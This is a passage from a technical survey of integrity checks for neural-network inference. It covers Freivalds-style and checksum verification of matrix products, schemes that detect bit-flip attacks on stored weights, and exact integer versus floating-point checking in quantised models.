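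Turmon and colleagues rejected the all-ones vector for checking the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Every wave except the constant one sums to zero, so an all-ones checksum cannot detect most changes to the input. They instead used a vector of random numbers, which they drew once and kept. It clearly outperformed a cosine vector that they also tried. They used randomness to avoid an unlucky match between the check vector and the structure of the problem, not for secrecy.

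Le Fèvre, Herault and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of several fault-tolerance methods*, go further and call ABFT and residual checking, their name for checks in Freivalds' style, "essentially similar". Both compare Cw with ABw for some vector w, and both miss an error matrix D exactly when Dw = 0. Both can also locate and correct errors, although earlier writers had credited only ABFT with this. In the authors' account, the methods differ in three design choices, which a designer can make largely independently:

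- A program can append checksums to the matrices or keep them separate. With appended checksums, one call to a fast multiplication routine handles everything. Separate ones leave the program's data structures alone.
- It can compute the input checksums before or after the product. Computing them afterwards lets the program add as many as the errors require, but it must still have intact copies of the inputs.
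- After detecting an error, it can recompute the whole product, recompute only the entries it has located, or solve equations built from the checksums to recover the right values.

Traditional ABFT appends checksums before the multiplication and uses them to solve for any wrong entries. Residual checking traditionally keeps the check vector w separate, applies it after the multiplication and repeats the multiplication if the check fails. Either method can use a random w, and Le Fèvre and colleagues recommend random vectors for ABFT too. Their argument that the two methods are similar is convincing for accidental errors. Against an attacker, the timing of the check matters more, because only a check made afterwards can draw its vector once the product C is final.

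They also timed the methods on matrices of up to 3,000 × 3,000 on a 16-core Intel setup, introducing errors by multiplying randomly chosen entries by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. When only the wrong entries were recomputed, ABFT and residual checking took almost the same time, and both were nearly as fast as unprotected multiplication unless errors were very common. The versions that solved equations were slower and sometimes failed to repair the matrix. Doing the whole multiplication twice was slowest at first, but with multiple threads it became faster than the selective methods at the highest error rates. Those rates are extreme. Even one error per billion operations, a middling rate in the experiments, means about 54 errors in a single product of the largest size. A deployed model would have far fewer, so detection would account for most of the overhead and the repair method would matter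 less.

### Checksums in neural network hardware

Many AI accelerators multiply matrices on a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours at each clock tick. Each unit contributes to many outputs, so one broken unit can corrupt many entries. For *Efficient Error Detection for Matrix Multiplication with Systolic Arrays on FPGAs* (2021), Libano, Rech and Brunhaver injected more than 618,000 faults into a 4 × 4 array on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Of the corrupted outputs, 27% had one wrong entry and 70% had several in a single row or column.

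Correcting single entries is of limited use against such faults, which also persist until someone reloads the chip's configuration. Libano and colleagues therefore used the single-number checksum, which only detects errors. By their operation counts, it adds 0.35% to the arithmetic in the convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, 0.81% in ResNet18 and 0.71% in ResNet50. In a second campaign of over 623,000 faults, the checksum detected 97.4%. They attribute the misses to faults in the interface, the control signals or the checker, and do not report how many errors cancelled. Still, the result suggests cancellation is rare for accidental faults, even when most of them corrupt several entries.

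*A Novel Fault-Tolerant Architecture for Tiled Matrix Multiplication* (Bal, Mummidi and colleagues, 2023) adds a one-sided checksum to two designs for the kind of matrix unit that Intel builds into server processors. The checksum added one clock cycle to operations of 129 and 320 cycles, less than 2% to the area, and 1.3% or 7.2% to the power, depending on the design. In simulations with 1,000 int8 inputs, it caught every injected error and raised no false alarms. The paper says this is expected because ABFT guarantees detection of all integer errors. The checksum does detect any single wrong entry, but it compares column sums, so it misses errors that cancel within a column. It would accept [[20, 21], [42, 51]], the last product in the earlier table, because the columns still add up to 62 and 72.

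Designs for language models often use checksums selectively. Xie and colleagues' circuit estimates how large and frequent the errors are and triggers a repair only when they are likely to harm the model's answers. It adds 1.42% to the circuit area and 1.79% to the power. Huang and colleagues protect only selected layers, partly because computing checksums adds memory reads when memory speed already limits the process. They recovered most of the accuracy lost to faults.

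Attention is harder to protect because it is not a single matrix product. It multiplies queries Q by keys K to get scores, applies softmax, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and multiplies the weights by a matrix of values V. Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, use one checksum for the whole sequence. For query i, the output is

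oᵢ = (1/ℓᵢ) × Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) vₖ,

where sᵢₖ is the score for key k, vₖ is row k of V, and ℓᵢ is the sum of the exponentials. The entries of oᵢ should therefore add up to the same formula with each vₖ replaced by the sum of its entries. The hardware attaches that sum to vₖ as an extra entry, computes the prediction along with the output, and adds the results for all queries into one number.

The design adds at most 5.3% to the chip area and less than 1.9% to the energy use. In 10,000 trials per model, each with one random flip in the hardware's registers, it detected between 96.9% and 98.9% of the faults. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the formula, which verifies the multiplication by V but not the scores or the softmax before it. The output and its prediction use the same scores and the same divisor ℓᵢ, so an error in the scores or the divisor changes both sides equally and should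 go undetected. Yet the injected faults included flips in the stored queries, which are used to compute the scores.

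## Corrupted weights and the product that a check certifies

If an error affects both sides of a check in the same way, the residual stays at zero and the check does not detect the error. This happens with wrong scores in the attention checksum, and with a flipped weight in any check that reads W from the same memory as the multiplication.

This is a serious gap because most fault attacks on neural networks flip bits in the memory that holds the quantised parameters (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024, *DeepNcode*).

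### A correct product of the wrong matrix

If corruption changes the weights from W to W + E, hardware that multiplies without error returns Y = X(W + E). A Freivalds check with check vector s then compares Ys with X((W + E)s), and these are equal for every s. More rounds or a larger set S would not help, because Y is the correct product of the matrices the check reads. An ABFT checksum also misses the corruption if the hardware sums the weights when it multiplies them.

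For example, take X = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and W = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], whose product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. One bit flips in the stored 7 (binary 0111) and turns it into 3 (binary 0011). The layer now returns Y = [[11, 22], [27, 50]], with both entries of the first column wrong. With s = (2, 3), the left side of the check is Ys = (88, 204). The checker multiplies the corrupted weights by s and gets (28, 30), and X times that vector is also (88, 204), so the wrong output passes.

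### Slalom's precomputed check

Tramèr and Boneh multiply the weights by the check vector in advance mainly to save time and memory, but this also solves the problem of corrupted weights. Before deployment, their system draws a secret vector s, computes s′ = Ws from clean weights and stores both vectors in a trusted environment. For each input row x and claimed output row y, it then tests whether

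y · s = x · s′,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The test never reads the weights that the hardware used. Tramèr and Boneh prove, as Lemma 3.1 of their paper, that it accepts any y other than xW with probability at most 1/|S|. They were concerned with a GPU that returns wrong products and do not discuss flipped weights, but the lemma does not depend on why y is wrong.

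To see why, substitute s′ = Ws into the difference between the two sides:

y · s − x · s′ = y · s − (xW) · s = (y − xW) · s.

Call the vector in brackets d. It is the difference between the output the system received and the output that clean weights and correct arithmetic would have given. Now suppose that the weights have changed by E and that the arithmetic has also added an error δ, so that y = x(W + E) + δ. Then

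d = xE + δ.

A pure weight fault has δ = 0, and a pure arithmetic fault has E = 0. In either case, if d is not zero, the proof of Freivalds' lemma applies to d unchanged, so the test accepts with probability at most 1/|S|. If d is zero, the output is correct despite the fault, and the test accepts it.

In the example, the clean weights give s′ = (28, 38), and the stored copy exposes the flip:

| Source of the weight-side vector | Vector | Ys | X times the vector | Verdict |
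|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights reread from memory | (28, 30) | (88, 204) | (88, 204) | accept |
| stored before the flip | (28, 38) | (88, 204) | (104, 236) | reject |

The residual is (−16, −32). In general, if one weight in row k and column j changes by ε, the residual for an input row x is xₖ × ε × sⱼ. Here ε is −4, sⱼ is 2, and the flipped weight multiplies the inputs 2 and 4. In a field, this product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. If xₖ is zero, the flipped weight had no effect on that output. If sⱼ is zero, the check misses every flip in column j for every input until someone draws a new s. A large S makes this risk very small, but checking more outputs with the same s does not reduce it.

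For a network of n linear layers, each checked with k rounds, the chance that a wrong answer passes every check is at most n/|S|ᵏ. Tramèr and Boneh use two rounds per layer and report a chance below one in 22 billion for a 50-layer network.

The guarantee depends on the stored vectors. If W was already corrupt when the system computed s′, the check certifies products of the corrupt matrix. A later accidental flip in s′ is safer, because it makes the check reject correct outputs instead of accepting wrong ones. Any deliberate change to the weights, such as further training, makes s′ out of date. An attacker who learns s can choose weight changes that the check cannot detect. Both vectors therefore need protection, but they are much smaller than W.

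For the image classifier VGG16, Tramèr and Boneh report that the memory needed falls from 550 MB to 36 MB. The model has 138.4 million weights, but its linear layers have only 9.1 million inputs in total, and s′ needs one number per input. Tramèr and Boneh save more space by using the same s for every layer. The 36 MB covers one round, so a second round with its own s′ would presumably double it.

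The saving depends on the type of layer. A convolution, the usual layer in image models, applies a small set of weights at many positions in the image, but s′ has an entry for every position. MobileNet, a classifier designed for phones, has 4.2 million weights and 5.5 million layer inputs, so its stored vectors would take more space than the weights. The saving is much larger in language models. For the Gemma-7B layer, s′ has one entry for every 3,072 weights.

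### Checksums and hashes of stored weights

The other way to deal with corrupted weights is to check them directly. A defender computes a short signature of the clean weights and stores it safely, then recomputes the signature while the model runs and compares the two.

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides the int8 weights of each layer into groups and computes a sum M for each group, with a secret key deciding which weights are subtracted. It keeps only two bits of M, the parities of ⌊M/256⌋ and ⌊M/128⌋. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes M by 128, so it always changes the second parity bit. Two such flips in one group leave that bit unchanged. The first parity bit changes if both flips move M in the same direction, but flips in opposite directions cancel and go undetected. RADAR therefore builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory. An attacker without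 the key and the grouping cannot tell which flips would cancel.

The focus on top bits fits the attack that Li and colleagues tested, which uses gradients to find the most damaging bits. On the image classifier ResNet-18, 913 of the attack's 1,000 choices were top bits. Ten flips cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, and RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten on average. It then set every weight in the flagged groups to zero, which restored accuracy to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and to 66.3% with groups of 128. This works because most weights are already close to zero.

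RADAR is worse at detecting flips in lower bits. A flip in the second-highest bit changes M by 64, which should alter the signature only about half the time. Li and colleagues say that an attacker limited to that bit needs about 30 flips instead of 10 to do similar damage to a smaller network, ResNet-20, and that a third signature bit would catch those flips.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, replace the sum with a hash, a short code computed from all the weights in a layer. HASHTAG uses the Pearson hash, which needs a table T that lists the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. It starts with a one-byte value h and processes the weights in a secret order, replacing h each time with

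T[h XOR w],

where XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If a single weight w changes, h changes at that step. Different values of h always lead to different table entries, so the difference lasts until the end and the final hash is wrong. HASHTAG therefore detects any change to one weight, whichever bits flipped. If two or more weights change, a later change can cancel an earlier one, which happens with probability 1/256.

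HASHTAG hashes only the layers that a sensitivity analysis ranks as most vulnerable. Hashing one to five layers detected every attack on six image classifiers, with no false alarms. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers are hashed, but they tested a standard attack that does not use this knowledge. The 100% detection rate is therefore little evidence of how HASHTAG would perform against an attacker who targets the unhashed layers.

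### Error-correcting codes

DeepNcode, by Velčický and colleagues, stores each four-bit weight as a codeword of seven to nine bits and each eight-bit weight as a codeword of 12 to 14 bits. Any two valid codewords differ in at least three bits, so one or two flips cannot turn one weight into another. The code also gives the most distant codewords to values that differ only in their top bit. In ordinary storage, a single flip turns 5 into −3, but with the seven-bit code that change takes seven flips.

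This choice reflects how attacks behave, since 80.4% of the weights changed in 3,700 simulated attacks on eight-bit networks had a flipped top bit. On average, DeepNcode multiplied the minimum number of bit flips needed for a successful attack by 6.6 to 7.6 for four-bit models and by 11.3 to 12.4 for eight-bit models. It makes attacks harder but does not certify that the weights are intact, and it relies on the decoding routine not being tampered with.

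SANAI avoids the extra memory by hiding its check bits in the weights themselves. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, describe a hardware checker that reads weights on their way from memory to the multipliers, and separate software that repairs them. They built two versions of the checker and flipped one bit in each of 8,774 blocks of 16 int8 weights, repeating the test for every bit position:

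| Flipped bit | Change in the weight | Detected by Design A | Detected by Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (sign) | 128 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 100% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.4% |

Design A treats the top seven bits of each of the 16 weights as a message. It writes 14 check bits, scrambled with a secret key, into the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. Valid codewords differ in at least five places, so the checker detects any combination of one to four flips among the 126 bits it covers. The code doesn't cover the lowest bits of the other two weights, so a flip there should go undetected, but it changes the weight by only one step.

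Design B adds up the 16 weights with secret plus and minus signs, divides the sum by 64, rounds it, and records only the result's parity (whether it is odd or even). Flipping bit 6 changes the sum by 64 and the result by one, so the parity always changes. Flipping bit 5 changes the sum by 32, which changes the parity only about half the time. Flipping the sign bit changes the sum by 128 and the result by exactly two, so the parity stays the same. Design B therefore misses every flip of the sign bit, the bit attackers choose most often, and Rahaman and colleagues made Design A their main version.

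The hardware only raises an alarm. Rahaman and colleagues also tried a version that corrected the weights itself, but when a block had one flip more than the code could correct, it wrote wrong weights without raising an alarm in 44% to 47% of cases. They left repair to the software, which uses a stronger code for the most sensitive layers. In one test, 160 flips chosen by the SilentStriker attack cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the MMLU exam from 70% to 37%, and the repair restored it to 70%.

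Rahaman and colleagues state in their abstract that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal when up to 12% of bits flip at random, but some of their detailed results show larger drops. At 12%, the image classifier ViT-B/16 fell from 85.6% to 77.9%. At 6%, the language model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.9% to 51.9% on MMLU, which they attribute to storing some check bits inside the layers they were corrupting. The software also leaves many layers unprotected. When it covered 10% of ResNet-18, it corrected every codeword after an attack with 500 flips, but ImageNet accuracy stayed at 1.5% because of damage outside the protected part.

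### Monitoring activations

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) looks for the effects of flipped weights in the activations. Counters in the chip record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations close to zero and how far the activations drift from a stored profile of the clean model. A small trained classifier then checks these statistics for signs of an attack. If it detects one, the system finds the layers with the largest shifts and resets the most extreme weights in each to that layer's average.

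Detection depends on how much a flip distorts the activations. For floating-point weights, BARE-AI was right about 95% to 98% of the time for exponent flips, 90% to 93% for sign flips and 70% to 75% for mantissa flips. Most of the flips it misses probably do little harm. False alarms are a bigger problem, because they occurred in about 3% to 4% of cases in tests with one to eight random flips. The classifier runs on every input, so at a 3% rate a service would get about 30,000 false alarms per million answers from an intact model, whereas Freivalds' check in exact arithmetic would give none.

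The reported accuracy and hardware overhead also belong to different detectors. The accuracy is for a combination of three machine-learning models running in software, while the overhead is for a much smaller neural network that Rahaman and colleagues designed to imitate that combination on the chip. Repair worked well for image classifiers but poorly for language models. After 100 bit flips, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 22%, and repair raised it only to 27%.

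### Storage and running cost

The costs below come from different models and machines, so they show only rough orders of magnitude:

| Scheme | Stored data | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Precomputed check | s and Ws | 36 MB for VGG16; one multiplication per input and output |
| RADAR | two bits per group of weights | 5.6 KB and 1.83% more time for ResNet-18 |
| HASHTAG | one hash and one table per chosen layer | 257 bytes per layer; at most 0.03% more time |
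| DeepNcode | a longer codeword for every weight | 50% to 125% more weight memory |
| SANAI, Design A | check bits inside the weights | 0.41% more chip area, no extra memory or delay |
| BARE-AI | clean activation statistics and a classifier | about 10% more time, under 4% more area |

HASHTAG's relative time overhead looks flatteringly low because Javaheripi and Koushanfar divide the hashing time by inference time on a slow embedded processor, which is 20.9 seconds for ResNet-18. On the same board's GPU, inference takes 198.5 milliseconds. Hashing two layers takes 0.7 milliseconds, about 0.35% of the GPU inference time.

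RADAR, HASHTAG and SANAI must process every weight they cover in each check. For the Gemma-7B layer, a RADAR-style sum would take about 75 million additions. The precomputed check takes 27,648 multiplications per token, so it needs far less computation when a model generates text for a single user. This advantage shrinks when a server processes many tokens each time it loads the weights, because the computation for a weight check does not grow with the number of tokens.

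### Faults that each kind of check covers

Weight checks and product checks test different things, and neither kind replaces the other:

| Fault | Product check that rereads W | Precomputed check | Direct weight check |
|---|---|---|---|
| flipped weight that changes the output | misses | detects | detects |
| flipped weight whose input is zero | accepts a correct output | accepts a correct output | detects |
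| wrong arithmetic in the product | detects | detects | misses |
| activation flipped before the product and the check read it | misses | misses | misses |
| flipped bias | misses | misses | detects only if it covers biases |

"Detects" here is subject to each scheme's own error rate and to the layers it covers.

The second row shows an advantage of weight checks. ReLU sets many activations to zero, so a flipped weight may have no effect until a particular input arrives. A direct check can find the flip before it causes a wrong answer. It can also trace the damage to a layer or a group of weights, which makes repair easier. The precomputed check shows only which outputs are wrong. A single residual combines all the errors in an output row, so it does not identify the weight that caused them.

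An advantage of the precomputed check is that it tests the finished output, so it does not matter when a weight changed. RADAR and SANAI inspect weights as they leave memory, and a fault between that point and the multiplier can still corrupt the product. HASHTAG hashes its chosen layers in parallel with inference, so the hash and the multiplication may read a weight at different moments.

Both kinds of check leave a gap at the biases and normalisation weights that Abumandour and colleagues attacked. A hash could cover these parameters with little overhead, but RADAR, HASHTAG and SANAI concentrate on the weight matrices. BARE-AI might detect such an attack because a badly wrong bias shifts the activations, but its published tests flip weights rather than biases.

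## Quantised inference and exact integer checks

A precomputed check can treat a nonzero residual as proof of a fault only if correct arithmetic always gives a residual of zero. Floating-point arithmetic rounds, so even a fault-free product can leave a nonzero residual. Quantised models multiply small integers, so their matrix products can satisfy Freivalds' check exactly on ordinary hardware.

### How quantisation works

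Quantisation writes each real number as a whole number of steps of a fixed size. In the simplest int8 scheme, the step is the largest magnitude in a group of numbers divided by 127, and every number in the group becomes the nearest multiple of it. Suppose a layer has the weights 0.423 and −1.27 and receives the inputs 2.54 and 0.60. The weight step is 0.01 and the input step is 0.02, so the weights become 42 and −127 and the inputs become 127 and 30. The hardware computes

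42 × 127 − 127 × 30 = 1,524

and multiplies the result by 0.01 × 0.02 to get 0.3048. Without quantisation, the answer would be 0.3124. The whole difference comes from rounding 0.423 to 42 steps, before the multiplication. An exact check tests whether 1,524 is the right sum for those integers. It cannot show whether quantisation has made the model worse.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) and *The Integer Alibi* (2026), two studies of int8 arithmetic, describe different ways of sharing steps. In *The Integer Alibi*, each token's row of inputs has one step and each output's column of weights has another. Both steps stay the same throughout a sum of K products, so the hardware can add the products as integers and rescale once at the end. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the step changes after every 128 products. The sum within a group is at most 128 × 127² = 2,064,512, which converts to float32 without rounding,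 but the hardware then adds the group sums in float32, where the order of addition affects the result. If the Gemma-7B layer used such groups, each output would combine 192 exact sums in floating point. An exact check could then cover the product within each group but not the final total.

### Why correct integer products leave no residual

The product of two int8 numbers is at most 16,384 in magnitude. *The Integer Alibi* shows that an int32 sum of K such products cannot overflow if K is at most 131,071. The Gemma layer, with K = 24,576, uses less than a fifth of the int32 range.

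Integer sums involve no rounding and give the same total in any order, so a GPU computes the same int32 values however it splits up the work. The two sides of Freivalds' check group the same products differently, so if the result is correct, they match exactly. Any nonzero residual therefore indicates an error in the product or the check, and no tolerance for rounding is needed. A designer may still ignore small residuals, as Xie and colleagues do for int8 language models.

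Floating-point hardware can also do exact integer arithmetic, provided that the numbers stay small. A float32 can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. The next whole number it can hold is 2²⁴ + 2, so 2²⁴ + 1 gets rounded. A sum of K int8 products can pass the 2²⁴ limit once K exceeds 1,040.

### Slalom's encoding

Tramèr and Boneh needed exact arithmetic for models trained in floating point, so Slalom converts them. It encodes each weight and input x as

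round(2ˡ × x), with l = 8.

Slalom multiplies weights and inputs by 2⁸ and rounds them, so a weight of 0.75 becomes 192 and an input of 1.5 becomes 384. Their product, 73,728, is scaled by 2¹⁶, so Slalom scales biases by 2¹⁶ to match. After the layer, it multiplies the output by 2⁻⁸ and rounds again. In this example the result is 288, which encodes the correct product, 1.125.

The check then works modulo the prime p = 2²⁴ − 3 = 16,777,213, keeping only remainders after division by p. These remainders form a field, so the 1/|S| bound applies. The prime is just below 2²⁴ because Slalom stores its integers as float32 numbers, which processors handle faster than integer types.

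On ImageNet, this encoding lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16, from 70.7% to 70.5% for MobileNet and from 76.9% to 76.4% for ResNet-50.

If no value is negative, the prime p has to exceed every value that the network computes, because the check cannot distinguish two numbers that differ by a multiple of p. With p = 16,777,213, if the correct output were 20,000,000, the check would also accept 3,222,787. If values can have either sign, p has to be more than twice the largest magnitude. For example, 10,000,000 and −6,777,213 differ by exactly p, although both are smaller than p in magnitude. Tramèr and Boneh report only that all values in their models stay within 2²⁴, which does not by itself rule out this confusion. A single flipped bit in a stored integer cannot cause it, though, because the flip changes the integer by a power of two, which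 is never a multiple of p.

The limit of 2²⁴ is also a property of the models tested, not a consequence of the encoding. Outputs carry a factor of 2¹⁶ before rescaling, so the real-valued outputs must stay below 2²⁴/2¹⁶ = 256. A model with larger outputs would need a smaller l or a larger prime.

*Maverick* avoids depending on the data. It uses 8-bit weights and the 31-bit prime q = 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1. For each weight matrix, it adds up the magnitudes of the integer weights behind each output and takes the largest total, L. It then chooses the input step so that no integer input exceeds a bound A with

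A × L ≤ (q − 1)/2.

No output can then wrap around, whatever the user types. Even if an output had 24,576 weights, all equal to 127, A could be 322, which still quantises inputs more finely than int8. The system converts each product back to floating point and quantises the input to the next product anew, so the integers do not grow from layer to layer.

The multiplications inside the check need more bits than the outputs. Tramèr and Boneh aim for a soundness error of about 1/2⁴⁰ per layer. A single round would need check-vector entries of about 40 bits, and multiplying those by 24-bit values would exceed 2⁵³, the limit up to which double-precision numbers hold every integer. They therefore run two rounds with entries between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹. Each product then stays below 2⁴³, and the program can add 1,024 of them before it has to reduce the total modulo p.

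### Wrap-around and zero divisors

Ordinary machine integers work modulo a power of two, not a prime. An int32, for example, keeps only the last 32 bits of a result, so it works modulo 2³². An int8 matrix product of normal size does not overflow an int32, but the sums inside a check are larger. In the Gemma layer, the 3,072 outputs for one token could add up to 1.2 trillion, several hundred times the int32 limit. That total would fit in a 64-bit integer but wrap around in 32-bit code.

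Wrapping causes no false alarms, but integers modulo 2³² do not form a field, so the 1/|S| bound no longer holds. They include zero divisors, nonzero numbers that can multiply to zero, and the chance of missing a flip depends on which bit flipped. Suppose bit t of one output flips, so that the error is 2ᵗ, and the check vector's entry r is equally likely to be any 32-bit integer. The check misses the flip when 2ᵗ × r is a multiple of 2³², which happens with probability 2ᵗ/2³²:

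| Flipped bit t | Size of the error | Chance that one round misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 8 | 256 | 1 in 16.8 million |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 1 in 256 |
| 31 | 2.1 billion | 1 in 2 |

In a field of about the same size, every row would show roughly 1 in 4.3 billion. The largest errors are the most likely to pass a check modulo 2³², though they are the ones an operator would most want to catch.

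The original version of the check, with 0/1 vectors, still works. Bennett and colleagues note that Freivalds' check works over any ring, a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication but not necessarily division. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) makes the same point about 0/1 vectors, but restricts the version that uses powers of a single random number to sufficiently large number systems. The argument for 0/1 vectors needs no division. If an entry is wrong by d and the rest of its row contributes q to the residual, the residual is q when the vector component r that multiplies the entry is 0, and q + d when r is 1. These cannot both be zero because d is nonzero, so at least one choice of r exposes the error.

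A larger set S cannot improve this guarantee of 1/2 per round modulo 2³², as the last row of the table shows. One round modulo a 31-bit prime can give a stronger guarantee than twenty such rounds. No published analysis seems to treat arithmetic modulo 2³² specifically, so these figures come from the general ring result and simple counting.

The check can also use several small primes. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018), the source of Künnemann's deterministic check, tests integer products of limited size modulo several primes in turn. A nonzero integer divisible by all of these primes must be at least as large in magnitude as their product. If the entries are small enough to keep the result below that bound, a result that is zero modulo every prime is zero.

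### An integer checksum for recommendation models

*Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a one-sided integer checksum developed at Facebook. It attaches the row sums of the clean int8 weights to the weight matrix as an extra column, so, like a precomputed check, it can detect weights that flip later.

The row sums do not fit in eight bits, and 32-bit arithmetic would be two to four times slower. Li and colleagues therefore store each sum modulo 127 and compare the totals modulo 127. A single flip in an int32 output changes the total by a power of two. No odd number above 1 divides a power of two, so the check detects the flip with any such modulus. They chose 127 because it is the largest odd number that int8 can hold. A modulus of 128 would miss every flip in bit 7 or above, just as one version of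 SANAI misses sign flips.

Flipped weights are harder to catch because the activation multiplies the change in the weight. Activations in this scheme run from 0 to 255, and the check misses the flip in any row where the activation is 0, 127 or 254, although an activation of 0 leaves that output correct anyway. If an output is replaced by an arbitrary wrong value, the check misses the error when the change is a multiple of 127, which by the paper's calculation happens less than 1% of the time.

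The paper also covers EmbeddingBag, an operation that looks up rows in a large int8 table, multiplies each by its own floating-point scale, adds an offset and sums the results. Because those sums are in floating point, the check needs a tolerance, which Li and colleagues set at a relative difference of one in 100,000. They injected one random bit flip per faulty run:

| Operation | Injected fault | Runs | Alarms |
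|---|---|---|---|
| int8 matrix product | flipped weight bit | 2,800 | 2,663 (95.1%) |
| int8 matrix product | flipped bit in an int32 output | 2,800 | 2,800 (100%) |
| int8 matrix product | none | 2,800 | 0 |
| EmbeddingBag | flip in the upper four bits of an entry | 200 | 199 (99.5%) |
| EmbeddingBag | flip in the lower four bits of an entry | 200 | 94 (47%) |
| EmbeddingBag | none | 400 | 38 (9.5%) |

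The integer check raised no false alarms, while the floating-point check raised them in almost one in ten correct runs and missed about half of the low-bit flips. Low-bit flips probably matter little, but the false alarms would make a service recompute many correct results. The paper does not explain why the 95.1% for flipped weights is lower than the 98.8% it calculated for a single input row with random activations.

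The integer check added less than 20% to the running time for all 28 matrix shapes tested, and less than 10% for 17 of them. For EmbeddingBag, the overhead was below 26%.

### Steps outside the exact product

A quantised layer rescales and rounds its int32 sums to produce inputs for the next layer. This step, called requantisation, invalidates a checksum because rounding two numbers and then adding them can give a different result from adding them and then rounding. Li and colleagues therefore check the int32 sums before requantisation, which leaves the step itself unchecked. They consider this gap minor because requantisation takes only about 2% of the running time for large matrices and 5% for small ones. The share of running time is a reasonable guide to the risk of accidental faults, but it is little help in predicting where an attacker would aim.

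Rescaling also limits how much of a model's computation is exact. In the layers that *The Integer Alibi* describes, the int32 sums are identical on every GPU, but they are then scaled in floating point and rounded to bfloat16. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) studies int8 scales that are powers of two. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two normally changes only its exponent, so the scaling itself adds no rounding error.

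Activation functions and normalisation also need separate protection. Slalom computes them inside the trusted environment. In *Maverick*'s verification-only mode, the server runs the whole model and the user's computer repeats the nonlinear steps. Floating-point results usually differ between a laptop and a data-centre GPU, so Maverick builds these steps using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, in a fixed order. The floating-point standard requires every processor to round these operations identically, so both machines get the same bits and the inputs to the next exact check match.

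In attention, softmax produces floating-point weights that go straight into another matrix product. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, argue that this rules out the finite-field check when the GPU computes the softmax itself. For the product, they use check vectors with Gaussian entries and a tolerance. For the exponentials, they use the fact that multiplying them corresponds to adding their exponents: if each yᵢ equals exp(sᵢ), then

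log(y₁ᵃ¹ × y₂ᵃ² × …) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

for any secret whole numbers a₁, a₂ and so on. The check needs only one logarithm per row, but it also works in floating point and needs a tolerance.

Weight-only quantisation also falls outside exact checking, because it stores the weights as small integers to save memory but converts them back to floating point before multiplying them by floating-point activations. A hash can still verify the stored integers exactly, but the product is rounded like any other floating-point product. EmbeddingBag similarly stores integers and sums in floating point, and the false alarms from its check suggest that int8 storage alone does not make a check exact.

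### Formats in use in 2026

How often an exact check is available depends on the number formats in which operators run their models, and there seems to be no public count of how widely each format is used. Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that large language models run in floating point. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) states that matrix products account for over 90% of the floating-point operations in these models, and that GPUs run these products in float16, bfloat16 or FP8. FP8, a family of eight-bit floating-point formats, takes as little memory as int8 but, as *Beyond Accuracy* points out, offers far fewer evenly spaced values.

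Released models show the same pattern. For its accuracy tests, *Maverick* started from official releases of Qwen3-32B in FP8 and Qwen2.5-72B in bfloat16, and from an FP8 version of Llama 4 published by Red Hat AI. Chen and colleagues loaded their four test models in float16. Int8 products are still in use, and *The Integer Alibi* and *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* study them in language models. However, an operator cannot assume that a new model will be released in int8.

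An operator can convert a floating-point model to integers first, as Slalom and Maverick do. *Maverick* reports that its conversion raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.04% for Qwen3-32B and 0.01% for Qwen2.5-72B, and lowered it by 0.2% for Llama 4. On this measure, the loss of quality is a minor obstacle to exact checking. The larger obstacle is that the operator has to serve the converted model, because checking integer products does not verify the original floating-point computation.

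## Floating-point rounding and the choice of a tolerance

An operator who serves a model in its original floating-point format cannot expect a residual of exactly zero, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the terms. For example, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. If the hardware adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right, the first sum is 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds to 256. The second 1 is lost in the same way, so the total is 256. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258, which is exact.

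The two sides of Freivalds' check add the same products in different orders, so rounding can make them disagree even when the matrix product is correct. Let A = [1, 1], B = [[256, 1], [0, 1]] and r = (1, 1), with all arithmetic in bfloat16. The product C = [256, 2] is exact, and Cr is 258. But Br rounds to (256, 1), and A(Br) then rounds to 256, so the residual is 2 even though no fault has occurred.

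A floating-point check therefore has to accept any residual below some tolerance. Setting the tolerance too low causes false alarms on healthy hardware, while setting it too high lets real faults pass.

### Residuals on healthy hardware

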